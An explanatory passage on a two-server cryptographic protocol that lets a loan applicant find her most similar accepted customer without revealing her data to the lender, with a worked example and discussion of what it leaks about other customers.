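Another cryptographic method hides Anna's data from the lender. An applicant who can apply only a limited number of times might want to know what would get her accepted before she reveals her income. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the most similar accepted customer without revealing to the lender either the applicant's data or which customer the search found.

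The basic version uses two servers that hold identical copies of the accepted customers' records. Anna picks a random number *Z* and sends 31 + *Z* to one server and 31 + 2*Z* to the other. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so each message looks completely random by itself. Each server calculates how far every customer is from the number it received and disguises the answer with random numbers that the servers share. After Anna subtracts the part that she can calculate from *Z*, she has two answers for each customer:

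$$a_1 = d + I, \qquad a_2 = d + 2I$$

*I* is a random-looking number that she does not know, and *d* is the squared distance between her and the customer. She can remove *I* by calculating 2*a*₁ − *a*₂, which leaves *d*. For a customer who earns €40,000, she might be left with *a*₁ = 581 and *a*₂ = 1,081, so *d* is 2 × 581 − 1,081 = 81. Since 81 is 9², the customer's income is €9,000 away from hers. She repeats this for every customer, picks the smallest distance, and uses a similar technique to fetch that customer's record.

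With 23 facts per person and 10,000 accepted customers, Anna and the servers exchange only 20,046 numbers in total. Other versions let her keep some facts fixed, such as her age, but need at least three servers.

Her income stays secret only if the servers don't share their messages. If they did, they could subtract one message from the other to get *Z* and then her income. A lender that ran both servers could do this easily, so an outside organisation would have to run one.

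The method does little to protect the customers' privacy. In the basic version, Anna learns her distance from each of them, and if income were the only fact in the records, she could work out almost everyone's income. Meel and colleagues also designed versions that reveal less, such as only the differences between distances. But Anna still gets one real person's record, which is how Lisa discovered Fiona's income.

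A lender could fill the database with invented profiles that its program would accept, instead of real people's data. It might then not need cryptography, because it could publish the whole list for people to search at home, but competitors could use the list to work out how the program decides.
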